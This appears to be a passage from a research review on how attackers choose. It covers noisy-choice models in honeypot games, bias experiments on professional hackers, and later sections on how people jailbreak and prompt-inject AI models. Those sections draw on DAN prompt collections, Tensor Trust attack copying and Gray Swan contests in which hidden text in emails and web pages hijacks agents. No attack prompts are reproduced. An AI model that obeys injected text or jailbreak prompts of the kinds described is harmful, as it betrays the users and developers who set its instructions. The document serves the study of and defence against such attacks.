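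A harder test kept the plan for λ = 2 but changed the attacker's rule of choice. In the 16-machine game with version 3 scores, the quantal plan did better than the perfect-rationality plan against 12 of 18 simulated attackers, worse against four, and about equally well against two. It did better against every attacker with bell-curve errors and against *satisficers*, who accept any target within half a point of the best. When satisficers always chose the acceptable target that was worst for the defender, the quantal plan led by up to 1.08 points.

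The four losses were small, between 0.12 and 0.24 points, and came against attackers who concentrated on a single best target. Some of these attackers chose it with a fixed probability and otherwise picked at random. Another ignored the defender's plan and chose the target that would be best if she placed the decoy uniformly at random, which was the tied target that the perfect-rationality plan had counted on. A plan that guards against unfavorable ties does slightly worse when the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor.

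Since most of the benefit came from handling ties, a different cautious plan might have done as well. Rahman and colleagues did not test MATCH, which limits the defender's loss from any error. They did test plans designed for the whole range of λ, either on average or in the worst case. Both averaged −77.22, barely better than the −77.25 of the plan designed for λ = 2.

### Half a point or 175%?

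The abstract of Rahman and colleagues' paper reports gains of 46% to 175%, which are hard to reconcile with leads of less than half a point. These percentages come from a separate test in which they varied the payoffs in 25 ways and the quantal plan won every time. They define the gain as the difference between the two plans' average utilities, as a percentage of the perfect-rationality plan's utility.

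Under that definition, the published utilities give far smaller gains. With version 3 scores, the averages of −77.25 and −77.44 give a gain of about 0.25%, and with version 2 scores, a lead of 14.5 points over a utility of about −80 gives a gain of 18%. The 25 variations include the capture reward and escape penalty used in the main tests, yet none has a gain below 46%. An 84% gain on −77.44 would mean a utility of about −12, far better than any plan achieved against the simulated logit attackers in that game.

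Rahman and colleagues rescaled the payoffs separately for each variation, which may explain the large percentages. A percentage gain in utility depends on where zero is on the scale. In the two-target game with λ = 5, the best plan improves the defender's utility from −4 to −2.44, a gain of 39%. Adding 3 points to all her payoffs would not change the game, but the same improvement would be from −1 to 0.56, a gain of 156%. Since the paper gives only percentages for the 25 variations, the leads in points are a better guide to the size of the benefit. They range from trivial to substantial, depending on how much the tied targets differ in how bad they are for the defender.

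All the attackers were simulated, so the results are evidence about planning, not about people. The simulated attackers were probably also more accurate than people. Rahman and colleagues cite human experiments that put λ between 0.5 and 2. But payoffs in Guards and Treasures ran from −10 to 10, while the formulas in the honeypot game give the attacker payoffs from roughly −40 to 110. If people respond to payoff differences as the logit formula assumes, a λ of 0.5 in the honeypot game corresponds to nearly 4 on the Guards and Treasures scale, far above the 0.91 estimated for intelligence experts. The 144 comparisons therefore tested the plan mainly against attackers who rarely made large mistakes.

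The identical servers raise another doubt, because the logit formula counts each copy as a separate option, as it does with the red and blue buses. With five tied machines, it predicts that 60% of attacks will hit the three Log4Shell servers. An intruder who first chose a flaw and then a machine might instead split his attacks evenly between Log4Shell and Ripple20, which would raise the perfect-rationality plan's shortfall from about 0.5 to 0.6 points. Rahman and colleagues suggest nested logit as the next step, along with estimating λ from real intrusions.

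## Biases of skilled hackers in controlled experiments, 2019–2026

Simulated attackers follow whatever rule a researcher gives them, and most of the people in security-game experiments were online workers who could see the odds on a screen. Someone breaking into a computer network, by contrast, has to find the targets and guess their value. From about 2019, researchers began to study trained hackers as they attacked realistic networks. They mostly looked for single biases, such as loss aversion, rather than a formula that would predict every choice.

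### From online workers to professionals

In *An Initial Study of Targeted Personality Models in the FlipIt Game*, Basak, Černý and colleagues had 155 online workers compete against a computer for control of six machines. Each machine had a known reward and a known cost of attack, so the researchers could fit a quantal response model. They sorted the players into three groups by behavior and estimated values of λ from 0.006, which is almost random choice, to 0.23. But using separate values hardly improved the fit, and defense plans that accounted for the different groups did about as well as a plan based on one λ for everyone. The researchers concluded that a single parameter was too simple.

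In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues (2019) argued that students and anonymous internet users lack the experience and mindset of a sophisticated attacker. They instead recruited *red teamers*, professionals whom organizations hire to attack their own networks and report the weaknesses. The Israeli intelligence experts in the 2013 study were also skilled, but they chose among gates with known payoffs. In questionnaires, the red teamers described themselves as more rational and less avoidant in their decisions than 1,919 online workers had in an earlier study.

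### The Tularosa study

More than 130 red teamers took part in the Tularosa study, each working alone for two days. They attacked a simulated company network with 50 real machines. The researchers added 50 decoys to the network for some participants. These looked real to a scan but could not be broken into. Some participants also read a warning that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was any.

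In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) compared groups among 123 of the participants. They measured, among other things, the use of EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows that worked on several of the machines.

| Decoys | Warning | EternalBlue alerts per person, real machines | Success messages | Failure messages |
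|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3.87 | 235 | 1,121 |
| No | Yes | 3.82 | 95 | 1,092 |
| Yes | No | 2.90 | 93 | 3,015 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.87 | 107 | 1,098 |

The decoys protected the real machines, especially when attackers had read the warning. Thirteen people in the groups without decoys copied valuable files, compared with six in the groups with decoys, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.055).

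Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute some of this behavior to biases. Attackers who faced decoys without a warning received nearly three times as many failure messages as any other group. The researchers suggest *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret unclear evidence as support for what one already believes, as an explanation. These attackers may have blamed their tools and tried again. Attackers who had read the warning reached their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others, apparently because they went looking for the deception. The researchers connect this search to the *sunk cost fallacy*, the tendency to continue with something because of the effort already put into it.

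But a reasonable attacker might have done the same. Attacks on real machines often fail too, so retrying makes sense for an attacker who has no reason to suspect a decoy. The failure messages are also group totals from 16 people, so a few persistent attackers could account for the difference, which was not statistically significant. Looking for a trap after a warning is also sensible. When decoys were present, they made up half of the machines and 52% of the machines named in commands. A perfectly rational attacker who could not tell decoys from real machines would have produced about the same figure.

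Exploratory analyses provide other evidence of bias in red teamers. *Are Cyber Attackers Thinking Fast and Slow?* reports confirmation bias and anchoring in what a small group of red teamers said aloud while working. Gutzwiller, Rheem and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the Tularosa data in *Exploratory Analysis of Decision-Making Biases of Professional Red Teamers* and found signs of confirmation bias and of *framing effects*, in which people respond differently to the same facts when the description changes. Neither experiment was designed to trigger these biases one at a time, so other explanations are hard to rule out.

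### ReSCIND and GAMBiT

In February 2024 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched ReSCIND (Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses). The program's manager, Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, who had led the Tularosa study, told CyberScoop that it was "flipping the table to make the human factor the weakest link in cyberattacks." IARPA wants researchers to identify the biases that matter in cyberattacks, find ways to induce them, and build software that adapts to the attacker it observes, so that defenders can cause attackers' errors as well as plan around them.

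One of the program's projects, GAMBiT, ran three rounds of experiments between July 2024 and March 2025. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) reports that 19 skilled attackers took part in the first round and 20 in each of the others. Each attacker spent two eight-hour days attacking their own copy of a simulated company network with about 40 machines.

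In the first round, the researchers planted *triggers*, each meant to provoke one of five biases:

- **Loss aversion:** a note pointed to passwords that offered quick access but a high risk of detection, while a slower and safer way in was also available.
- **Base-rate neglect**, or ignoring how common something is: some account names suggested administrator rights that the accounts did not have.
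- **Availability**, or giving too much weight to what stands out: worthless files had memorable names.
- **Confirmation bias:** login keys that did not work tempted attackers to keep trying them and explain away the failures.
- **Sunk cost:** a protected file of little value invited repeated attempts to open it.

The second round had no triggers and served as a control. In the third, refined triggers were placed where attackers were more likely to find them. The researchers recorded keystrokes, commands, network traffic and the attackers' own notes. The attackers also took tests of reflection, personality, risk-taking and resistance to framing.

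Beltz and colleagues published the data without a full analysis. They write that biases measurably affected the attackers' progress but give no effect sizes. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), a companion paper on the triggers, describes one participant who interacted with them more often toward the end of the 16 hours. Fatigue may have made this participant more prone to bias, or they may not have come across the triggers earlier.

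Beltz and colleagues describe another ReSCIND study, PsyCCDEF, in which 111 experts took classic tests of bias built into cybersecurity problems. They report that 81% of the biases from the earlier literature also appeared in this study. Expertise evidently does not prevent these biases, at least on problems designed to reveal them.

### Loss aversion: strong in theory, hard to find

In *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025) looked for loss aversion in notes that hackers kept during a two-day ReSCIND exercise. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to divide the notes into actions and pick out *persistence techniques*, which are ways to keep access to a machine after breaking in. They reasoned that people who hate losses would work harder to keep what they had.

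The attackers used about 14 such techniques each, ranging from 6 to 27. Those who described themselves as less willing to take risks tended to use more of them, but the correlation of −0.43 was not quite significant (p = 0.065). Willingness to take risks was significant in a regression with several predictors (p = 0.045), though the regression as a whole was not (p = 0.133). Resistance to framing, which is closer to prospect theory, had correlations of only −0.09 and −0.20. Hans and colleagues give the sample size as 17, but their statistics imply 19.

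This is weak evidence for loss aversion, because people can dislike risk without giving losses extra weight, and keeping access is part of a hacker's job. The measure also depends heavily on the data source. Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025, *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*) classified alerts from network traffic in GAMBiT's second and third rounds and found persistence techniques for only one of 33 attackers.

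Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test, using money, in *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*. They analyzed results from 17 university students with experience of web security or hacking competitions. The students faced three hacking tasks in a row, worth $5, another $10 and another $20. After each success they could stop and keep their winnings, but if they continued and failed, they would lose everything they had won. Some ran out of time, but nobody chose to stop.

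A loss-averse player might have continued too. A player who looks only one stage ahead and weights losses by the standard multiplier of 2.25 should risk $5 to win another $10 if the chance of success is above 53%, and $15 to win another $20 if it is above 63%. Players who had just solved a task may well have been that confident. Yang, Grandel and colleagues suggest that curiosity and the challenge mattered more than the prize, and they acknowledge that the stakes may have been too small.

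Researchers also disagree about what a loss-averse hacker would do. In GAMBiT's design, persisting with the risky shortcut is the sign of loss aversion. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (Carney, Hans and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the opposite example, an attacker who refuses a noisy but effective method because he might lose his access.

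Prospect theory allows both caution and risk-taking. An attacker who regards his access as a gain will protect it, while one who feels he is already behind may gamble to catch up, because in the theory each further loss hurts a little less than the one before. Predicting which he will do requires knowing his reference point, which is unknown in these experiments.

### Ambiguity aversion: a faint signal

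Hackers also rarely know the odds of success, so Carney and colleagues looked for *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In the classic example, people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. A hacker with this preference would attack a standard Windows server, whose flaws are well documented, before a custom-built program.

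One model of ambiguity aversion estimates how uncertain each option is from how new and complex it is and how much its past success has varied. The model raises its estimate of an attacker's ambiguity aversion when the attacker picks a safe option over a more rewarding but uncertain one. Over 1,583 observations from 29 GAMBiT participants, the estimated probability of ambiguity aversion averaged 0.21, while estimates from the project's existing model of loss aversion averaged 0.44. The new model's estimate exceeded 0.5 in 15% of cases, and the older model's never did.

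Carney and colleagues interpret the higher average as a sign that loss aversion explains more of the behavior. But averages from two differently built models are hard to compare, and the study did not test either model's output against an independent measure of the bias. Estimates that cluster just below 0.5 may only mean that the loss-aversion model had little evidence to work from. The researchers describe their own model's settings as largely exploratory. They also think the exercise gave attackers little reason to avoid the unknown, because a failed attack wasted time but did not get the attacker removed from the network.

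### Stopping too soon and following false clues

The clearest result came from the second half of the web-security study, in which the same 17 students searched a website containing eight hidden flags. They had no time limit and believed they would earn $2 for each flag they found. The researchers were looking for *satisfaction of search*, a bias first described in radiologists, who sometimes miss a second abnormality after finding the first.

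Two coders read the students' answers about how the task had gone and judged that six had stopped because they were satisfied and believed they had found everything. These six found about two fewer flags than the others (p = 0.029). The effect is large, but the researchers did not assign anyone to be satisfied. Some students may have found fewer flags because they were satisfied too early, while others may have felt finished because they lacked the skill to see what was left. Either way, their mistake was believing that nothing remained to be found, since stopping would have been sensible if that were true.

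*A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (Hitaj, Denker and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized test at hacker events in Bangkok and Turin. *Representativeness* is the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits the available evidence, even when that evidence is thin. Participants had to break into a website through one of two pages, only one of which had a flaw. Some saw a log file that mentioned the harmless page far more often than the vulnerable one. Others saw a log with irrelevant entries or no log. Each version of a challenge had 26 to 30 players in Turin but only 7 to 9 in Bangkok.

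The logs had no significant effect on which page players tried first in either challenge at either event. They seemed to affect how long players stayed on a page, but only in one of the two challenges. In Bangkok, players who saw the misleading log spent an average of 31 seconds on the harmless page, compared with 10 seconds for the others (p = 0.016). In Turin, players who saw the misleading log spent 6 seconds on the vulnerable page, compared with 17 seconds for the others (p = 0.008).

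The Bangkok result is weaker than it looks because the test apparently counted repeated visits by the same person as independent. Its p-value implies about 50 observations, but they came from only 16 people. Hitaj and colleagues call their results "slightly contradictory" and say more study is needed.

### Reflection, risk and the choice of tactics

Kim and colleagues asked whether psychological tests could predict how a hacker attacks. They studied 17 people from GAMBiT's control round and 16 from the third round, and sorted 1,964 actions into 11 types. Reconnaissance (scanning and information-gathering) made up 71% of the actions.

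All four test scores were related to the choice of technique. The strongest pattern involved the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check an answer that comes easily but is wrong. Scoring one standard deviation higher on this test was associated with 2.3 times as much movement between machines and with less reconnaissance. Greater willingness to take risks was associated with more attempts to gain access and collect data.

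The reported p-values overstate the certainty of these effects. The counts varied 3.6 times as much as expected under the statistical model. In this kind of model, the extra variation makes standard errors too small, although Kim and colleagues write that it makes their tests more cautious. A common rough correction would nearly double the standard errors, and none of the 12 individual effects would then be significant at the 5% level. The overall tests for reflection and one of the two framing scores would still be significant, but those for risk-taking and the other framing score would not.

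Neither the triggers (p = 0.189) nor expertise (p = 0.584) had a significant effect. But the test compared only total activity in the two rounds. An attacker who wasted hours on a planted file and did less of something else could have had the same total.

### Why these studies rarely fit a full choice model

The security-game researchers could estimate λ because they had set the payoffs. Estimating it is harder for a hacker in a simulated network, who can type any command, may not notice the best target, and has private guesses about what will work. The Tularosa researchers had no agreed measure of success, because attackers might want to stay hidden, steal files or map the network.

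Carney and colleagues show what a fuller model would need. They describe an earlier loss-aversion model in which the chance that an attacker chooses an aggressive action over a stealthy one is

1 / (1 + e^(−μ(εₐ − εₛ)))

This is the logit formula for two options, with μ in place of λ. The terms εₐ and εₛ are the attacker's subjective utilities for the aggressive and stealthy actions, and both depend on how strongly the attacker dislikes losses. To use the formula, an analyst has to guess the gains, losses and probabilities that the attacker has in mind, and these guesses can be wrong, just as they could in the poaching studies.

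These experiments give prospect theory little support, but they do not refute it. The correlation between caution and persistence techniques fits the theory, as do the signs of framing effects in the Tularosa data. The weak framing correlations in the hackers' notes do not fit it, and the students who kept risking their winnings are evidence against strong loss aversion at small stakes. None of the experiments measured how hackers weigh known probabilities, which is the other half of the theory. Satisfaction of search and representativeness concern what attackers believe, so evidence for them is not evidence for prospect theory.

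A result from October 2026 is similarly hard to interpret. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), online workers defended a six-node network for 40 rounds. They tended to repeat choices that had succeeded and avoid ones that had failed. The paper interprets this as consistent with prospect theory, but ordinary learning from experience would produce the same pattern, which also appeared among players in the poaching game. The participants were also not professionals, and they played as defenders rather than attackers.

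*Bounded Reasoning* recommends about 175 people per group to detect a small effect of 0.3 standard deviations. GAMBiT's rounds had 16 or 17 people each, so a comparison between them has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about three times that size.

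## How people who jailbreak AI models behave, 2023–2026

Studies of hackers in simulated networks had few participants, because skilled attackers are scarce and researchers have to watch each one for hours or days. People who jailbreak AI models are easier to study in large numbers. A *jailbreak* is a prompt or method that gets an AI model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Anyone who can write can attempt one, and each attempt leaves a text that researchers can collect and trace as it spreads from person to person.

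### How jailbreak prompts spread

The earliest large collection of jailbreak prompts covers the year after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Users had labeled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared jailbreaks only once. Another 28 accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They shared about nine each, so 3.5% of the accounts may have supplied as much as 18% of the jailbreaks. The busiest account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days.

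Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 groups. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these came from two accounts and lasted 42 days on average. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users pass on and adapt prompts that prove effective and stop using the others. Comments under the posts were often about whether a prompt worked, which supports this. But a group with more prompts will tend to involve more accounts and last longer whatever the quality of its prompts, so group size is weak evidence that users selected for success.

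New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One group's prompts took much longer to spread from Discord, 109 days to websites and 142 days to Reddit, because its members had asked one another not to post them in public. From September 2023, more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks came from websites.

Jailbreakers had reason to keep their prompts secret, because a jailbreak could stop working once the developer knew about it. The 55 prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded 69% of the time on a version of ChatGPT from March 2023. On the version released that November, 39 of them succeeded less than 10% of the time.

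### Curiosity, craft and credit

In *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were prominent in the first online discussions of how to make language models misbehave. They included security testers, professors, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Some worried about harm and wanted to show that companies had less control over their models than they believed. Others mentioned their careers, or the attention they got for a clever post.

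Several participants compared the work to magic or alchemy, because they tried things without knowing why they worked. Most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on one attack, and most had no system for recording what they had tried. They borrowed freely from one another and were careful to give credit. One participant described about a dozen active people on Twitter who kept building on the same idea, as in improvised comedy.

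For people with these motives, getting past the model's defenses is only part of the reward. A well-known jailbreak may work and still bring little satisfaction or attention, so they have a reason to invent new ones as well as copy. But the interviews are poor evidence of how common each motive is, because Inie and colleagues looked for people who shared their work openly. They also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal.

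### Experts imitated and novices improvised

For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues recruited 92 people to try to get GPT-3.5, then the widely available model behind ChatGPT, to write a believable fake news story. Half had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 5 out of 10 ("novices"), and half from 6 to 10 ("experts"). They could make as many attempts as they liked, and everyone received a $15 gift card whatever the result.

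Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and the model refused every time. Most experts adapted well-known jailbreaks and often kept the same keywords. Yu and colleagues count 41 who did so and give the share as 95.3%, although 41 out of 46 is 89%. Experts generally got more detailed answers and succeeded more often than novices.

Many novices succeeded too, and their prompts were more varied than the experts'. They devised one approach that was new to the researchers, and everyone who used it succeeded at least once. Yu and colleagues suggest that novices were more original because they had seen fewer examples. If so, knowing existing jailbreaks gave experts a head start but narrowed what they tried. However, the researchers grouped people by their self-ratings, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Participants also received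 a fixed payment, so the experiment is a better guide to how people begin than to what they do when they can earn more by succeeding.

### Tensor Trust, a game of attack and defense

Testing whether people copy successful attacks requires data on which attacks each person has seen and which they later use. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) draws both kinds of data from Tensor Trust, an online game that other researchers released in 2023. Each player owns a virtual bank account guarded by a language model. The owner gives the model instructions and a secret access code, and other players send it texts to try to get into the account. An attack succeeds only if the model replies "access granted" and nothing else. A successful attacker takes 5% or 10% of the balance, while a failed attack earns the defender a small reward.

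These attacks are *prompt injections*, texts that lead a model to disregard the instructions of whoever set it up. They are closely related to jailbreaks, but they target another player's instructions rather than the refusals a developer trained into the model.

Owners can open a history of the attacks on their account. It shows the full text of each attack, the model's reply, whether the attack succeeded and how much money it took. The designers wanted the history to help players repair their defenses, and also expected players to copy successful attacks from it. Players can't read other people's attacks anywhere else in the game.

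Chen and colleagues analyzed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. In about 416,000 of these, 3,244 people attacked other players, and 7.9% of those attacks succeeded. In the rest, players tested texts on their own defenses or in a practice area.

### Copying the attacks that worked

Counting how often players use attack texts they have received would exaggerate copying. Active players both receive and send more attacks, so they will sometimes use a text they have received even if they learned it elsewhere. Chen and colleagues therefore compared different attack texts for the same player at the same moment.

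Each time a player first received a text, the researchers drew up to five other texts for comparison. Other players had sent these in the previous 24 hours to accounts with the same AI model and a similar balance. The player had never used the comparison texts and did not receive them in the following 14 days. Because each comparison is within the same player, a difference in use cannot simply reflect how active that player was. The table shows how often players used the received and comparison texts against someone else within a week.

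| Text | Number of cases | Used within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Received, and the attack succeeded | 13,839 | 10.0% |
| Received, and the model revealed the access code | 7,164 | 7.4% |
| Received, and the attack was a near-miss | 9,621 | 1.0% |
| Received, and the attack failed | 215,205 | 0.72% |
| Matched text, never received | 1,220,305 | 0.03% |

The result for successful attacks is robust. Players were 8.8 to 10.0 percentage points more likely to use an attack that had beaten them than a matched text, depending on the adjustments for the text and its popularity. Of the reuse over two weeks, 81% came on the first day. Players used the attacker's other texts no more often than matched texts, whereas they might have used them more if they and the attacker belonged to the same chat group.

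The evidence that players copied failed attacks is much weaker. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the text and its popularity, players were slightly less likely to use a failed attack they had received than a matched text. Failed attacks account for slightly more of the reuse than successful ones, about 1,550 cases compared with 1,380, because failures were so common. Many of the players who reused them might have used the same texts anyway.

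Chen and colleagues see the pattern as consistent with *payoff-biased copying*, in which people copy what they have seen work more than what is common. Their regressions also show that players were less likely to reuse a text when more people were using it. This is the opposite of copying the crowd, though it may be because defenders had adapted to the text by then. Attackers in SHARP, the model fitted to the poaching game, are similarly drawn to what has succeeded, but the players Chen and colleagues studied learned from attacks that other people had used successfully against them.

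### Near-misses

In a near-miss, the model began its reply with "access granted" but added more text, so the game scored the attack as a failure. A research assistant who did not know the purpose of the study read a sample of these replies and judged that 69% granted access and another 29% partly did. Players still treated near-misses like ordinary failures. After adjustment, they reused near-misses 0.5 percentage points less often, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

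In 58% of near-misses, the same attacker broke into the account within the next hour, almost always with a different text. Attackers then reused the successful text 18% of the time and the near-miss 1.4% of the time. The game scores an attack as a failure if the model only reveals the access code, but the attacker can then enter the code and rob the account. Attackers seemed to notice these thefts, since they reused 9.5% of such attacks when a theft followed within an hour and 3.0% otherwise.

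Chen and colleagues conclude that players responded to whether an attack succeeded, and were not drawn to failed attacks whose replies looked like success. But the game did not record which entries in the history players opened. If players opened only the entries marked as successes, they never saw the misleading replies, and those failed attacks would rarely spread even if players were bad at telling them from successes.

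Players went on to use reworded versions of a near-miss about as often as reworded versions of a success, which seems to contradict the main result. Some of these versions may have been the texts the attacker later used to break in. When Chen and colleagues counted only versions that the player was the first to use, the increase after a near-miss was smaller and no longer significant.

### Who copied, and how much it mattered

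Players who had just lost money to an attack were no more likely to attack someone in the following week than players who had received a failed attack, but they were more likely to reuse the text of the attack they had received. Compared with a failed attack, a successful one raised the chance of reuse by 0.4 percentage points among players who had made no attacks in the previous week and by 17.4 points among those who had made 50 or more.

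Only 77 of the 3,244 attackers had received an attack before they made their first, and six of those 77 began with a text they had received. Copying was therefore a habit of people who were already attacking. The game provides little evidence about whether victims become attackers, because its purpose was to attack other players.

Chen and colleagues also worked backward from about 300,000 attacks to find where the attack texts came from. The table includes 18,817 successful hijacks, in which the text made the model grant access directly instead of revealing the code.

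| Attacker's history with the text | Share of attacks | Share of successful hijacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the same text before first using it | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Received a similar text first | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| First person in the game to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Others had used it, but the attacker had not received it | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Reusing texts worked better than writing new ones. Texts that the attacker had received earlier made up under a tenth of attacks but 23.2% of successful hijacks. That figure shows only that the attacker received the text before using it, since a player may have learned it outside the game in between. Texts that others had used but the attacker had not received did almost as well as received ones, which suggests that a proven text works about as well however an attacker finds it. Original texts usually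 failed, but players wrote so many that these still produced nearly half of the hijacks.

Some victims also improved their defenses. After 73% of break-ins, the victim did not return to the game within a week. When victims did return, they changed their defense 78% of the time and used the same kind of attack on someone else 45% of the time. In the 203 break-ins that allowed a full comparison, the success rate of similar attacks fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the repaired defense than against other players' defenses.

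### Contests and bounties

AI companies and government institutes now sponsor public contests in which people try to make models misbehave, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. Gray Swan ran one in late 2025 to test whether text hidden in emails, files and web pages could make AI agents do something harmful without telling the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

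The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and about 88% of the successes. If the same people led on both counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else but tried far more, about 4,800 times each compared with fewer than 80 for the others. Persistence would then explain most of why successes were so concentrated, although the leaders may have been more skilled and spent more of their attempts on harder targets.

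A few people also supplied the ideas that worked most widely. Five groups of attacks worked across several scenarios, and four of those groups each came entirely from a different participant. One of the four participants submitted a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and against nine models.

Participants made about 19,600 attempts on the weakest model and 12,000 on the strongest, a smaller gap than one might expect given that 8.5% of attempts succeeded on the weakest and 0.5% on the strongest. They had to discover the difference in success rates themselves, because the organizers hid the models' names and shuffled their order. Some participants may also have enjoyed the harder challenge.

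An earlier and larger Gray Swan contest ran from March to April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports almost 2,000 participants, about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes, a success rate of 3.4%. Some of the $171,800 in prizes went to those with the most successes, which rewards reusing a working attack. Other prizes went to the first person to break a model, which gives people more reason to try something new. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the hidden-text contest up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty.

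Success looks less concentrated in a ten-day competition that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box held in September 2025. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 504 people registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks and 72 solved all of them. Those 72 people, 14% of those who registered, produced 45% of the solutions. But each task counted only once per player, so players couldn't add to their totals by repeating a successful attack.

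The final task, which was the hardest, separated the players more clearly. Of the 124 players who solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved it, compared with one of the other 93 active players. Bozdemir and colleagues also report that 98% of active players solved the easiest task, but that figure is bound to be high because they define "active" as having solved at least one task. Among everyone who registered, 42% solved the easiest task.

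### Players, paid testers and malicious users

People in these studies attacked for different reasons than someone who wants to misuse a model. Tensor Trust players competed for virtual money, had permission to attack and learned immediately whether they had succeeded. Contest participants competed for real money under published rules. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could also read the agent's whole conversation before attacking, which real attackers usually cannot do.

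A malicious user may need only one answer on one subject, must judge whether the answer is correct, and could lose an account or face prosecution. Such a person has little reason to make thousands of attempts on many targets and good reason to keep a working jailbreak private. They might be even more inclined than a hobbyist to copy a proven jailbreak, since they want the result and may have no interest in devising jailbreaks. These are guesses, because none of the studies observed people known to intend harm. Shen and colleagues' collection probably includes prompts from some such people, but an account's posts seldom show what its owner wanted.

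The Tensor Trust figures also come from prompt injection against models from 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the defending model in 78% of attacks on other players, and most of the rest were against Claude Instant and PaLM 2. The success rates are therefore no guide to current models. The habit of copying what works may last longer, but it helps attackers only while the copied text still works. In the game, each victim had to repair their own defense, so a copied attack could still succeed against other players. A company can stop a jailbreak for everyone at once by updating its model.

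## Do noisy-choice models describe jailbreak communities better?

People who jailbreak AI models try many prompts, fail most of the time and reuse what works. At first sight, they resemble the noisy attackers of quantal response more than the perfectly rational attacker. No published study appears to have fitted quantal response, SUQR or prospect theory to jailbreakers' choices, so the case for noisy choice has to rest on evidence that researchers collected for other purposes.

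### Jailbreaking as a security game

The simplest game model of jailbreaking gives the attacker 1 point for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) uses this scoring for a conversation of several rounds. In each round the defender commits to a response, and the attacker sees it and writes the next prompt. Both sides look ahead and choose their best move, so the attacker is perfectly rational. The model can explain why a reply that seems safe, such as redirecting the user, may leave the attacker better placed in the next round. But extra attempts don't lower the attacker's score, so the attacker has no reason to give up early or to prefer a quick method to a slow one.

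To apply a noisy-choice model, an analyst first has to decide what the attacker is choosing among. The natural counterpart of a target is a *method*, meaning a prompt or a group of similar prompts. Coverage xᵢ is then the chance that the model's defenses block method i. The reward Rᵃ is what the answer is worth to the attacker, and the penalty Pᵃ is what a blocked attempt costs him, for example through the risk of losing his account. Each attempt also takes an effort cᵢ, whether or not it works:

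Uᵢᵃ = xᵢPᵃ + (1 − xᵢ)Rᵃ − cᵢ

Suppose an attacker gains 10 points for getting the answer and loses 0.2 for a blocked attempt, 0.1 for the effort of copying a known prompt, and 1 for the effort of writing a new one. The defenses block the known prompt 84% of the time and the new one 96% of the time, roughly the rates that Chen and colleagues found for received and original texts in the game Tensor Trust. The known prompt then has an expected value of 1.33 points and the new one −0.79. A perfectly rational attacker always uses the known prompt, but a logit attacker with λ = 0.55, the estimate from Guards and Treasures, writes a new one 24% of the time.

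Jailbreaking differs from a security game in several ways. Jailbreakers can't see the coverage probabilities and have to learn them by trying. One filter can block many methods at once, so a company doesn't divide a fixed number of guards among them, but a stricter filter also refuses more harmless requests. Attackers can invent new methods. They also rarely stop after a single attempt, whereas most models in this field predict a single choice.

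### What each model predicts

The comparison should include two other models of the attacker. A *rational learner* doesn't know the odds, but he updates his beliefs correctly and plans his attempts to make the best use of what he learns. An attacker who uses *payoff-biased copying* tends to copy methods that have worked well for others, which requires no calculation.

| Model | Spread of attempts | Costly mistakes | Effect of a larger reward | Effect of past luck |
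|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational attacker who knows the odds | One method, unless several tie | None | None unless the ranking changes | None |
| Quantal response | Every method, better ones more often | Rarer the more they cost | Fewer mistakes | None |
| SUQR | Every method, less-blocked ones more often | Depend on the weights, not on the expected loss | None if every method leads to the same answer | None |
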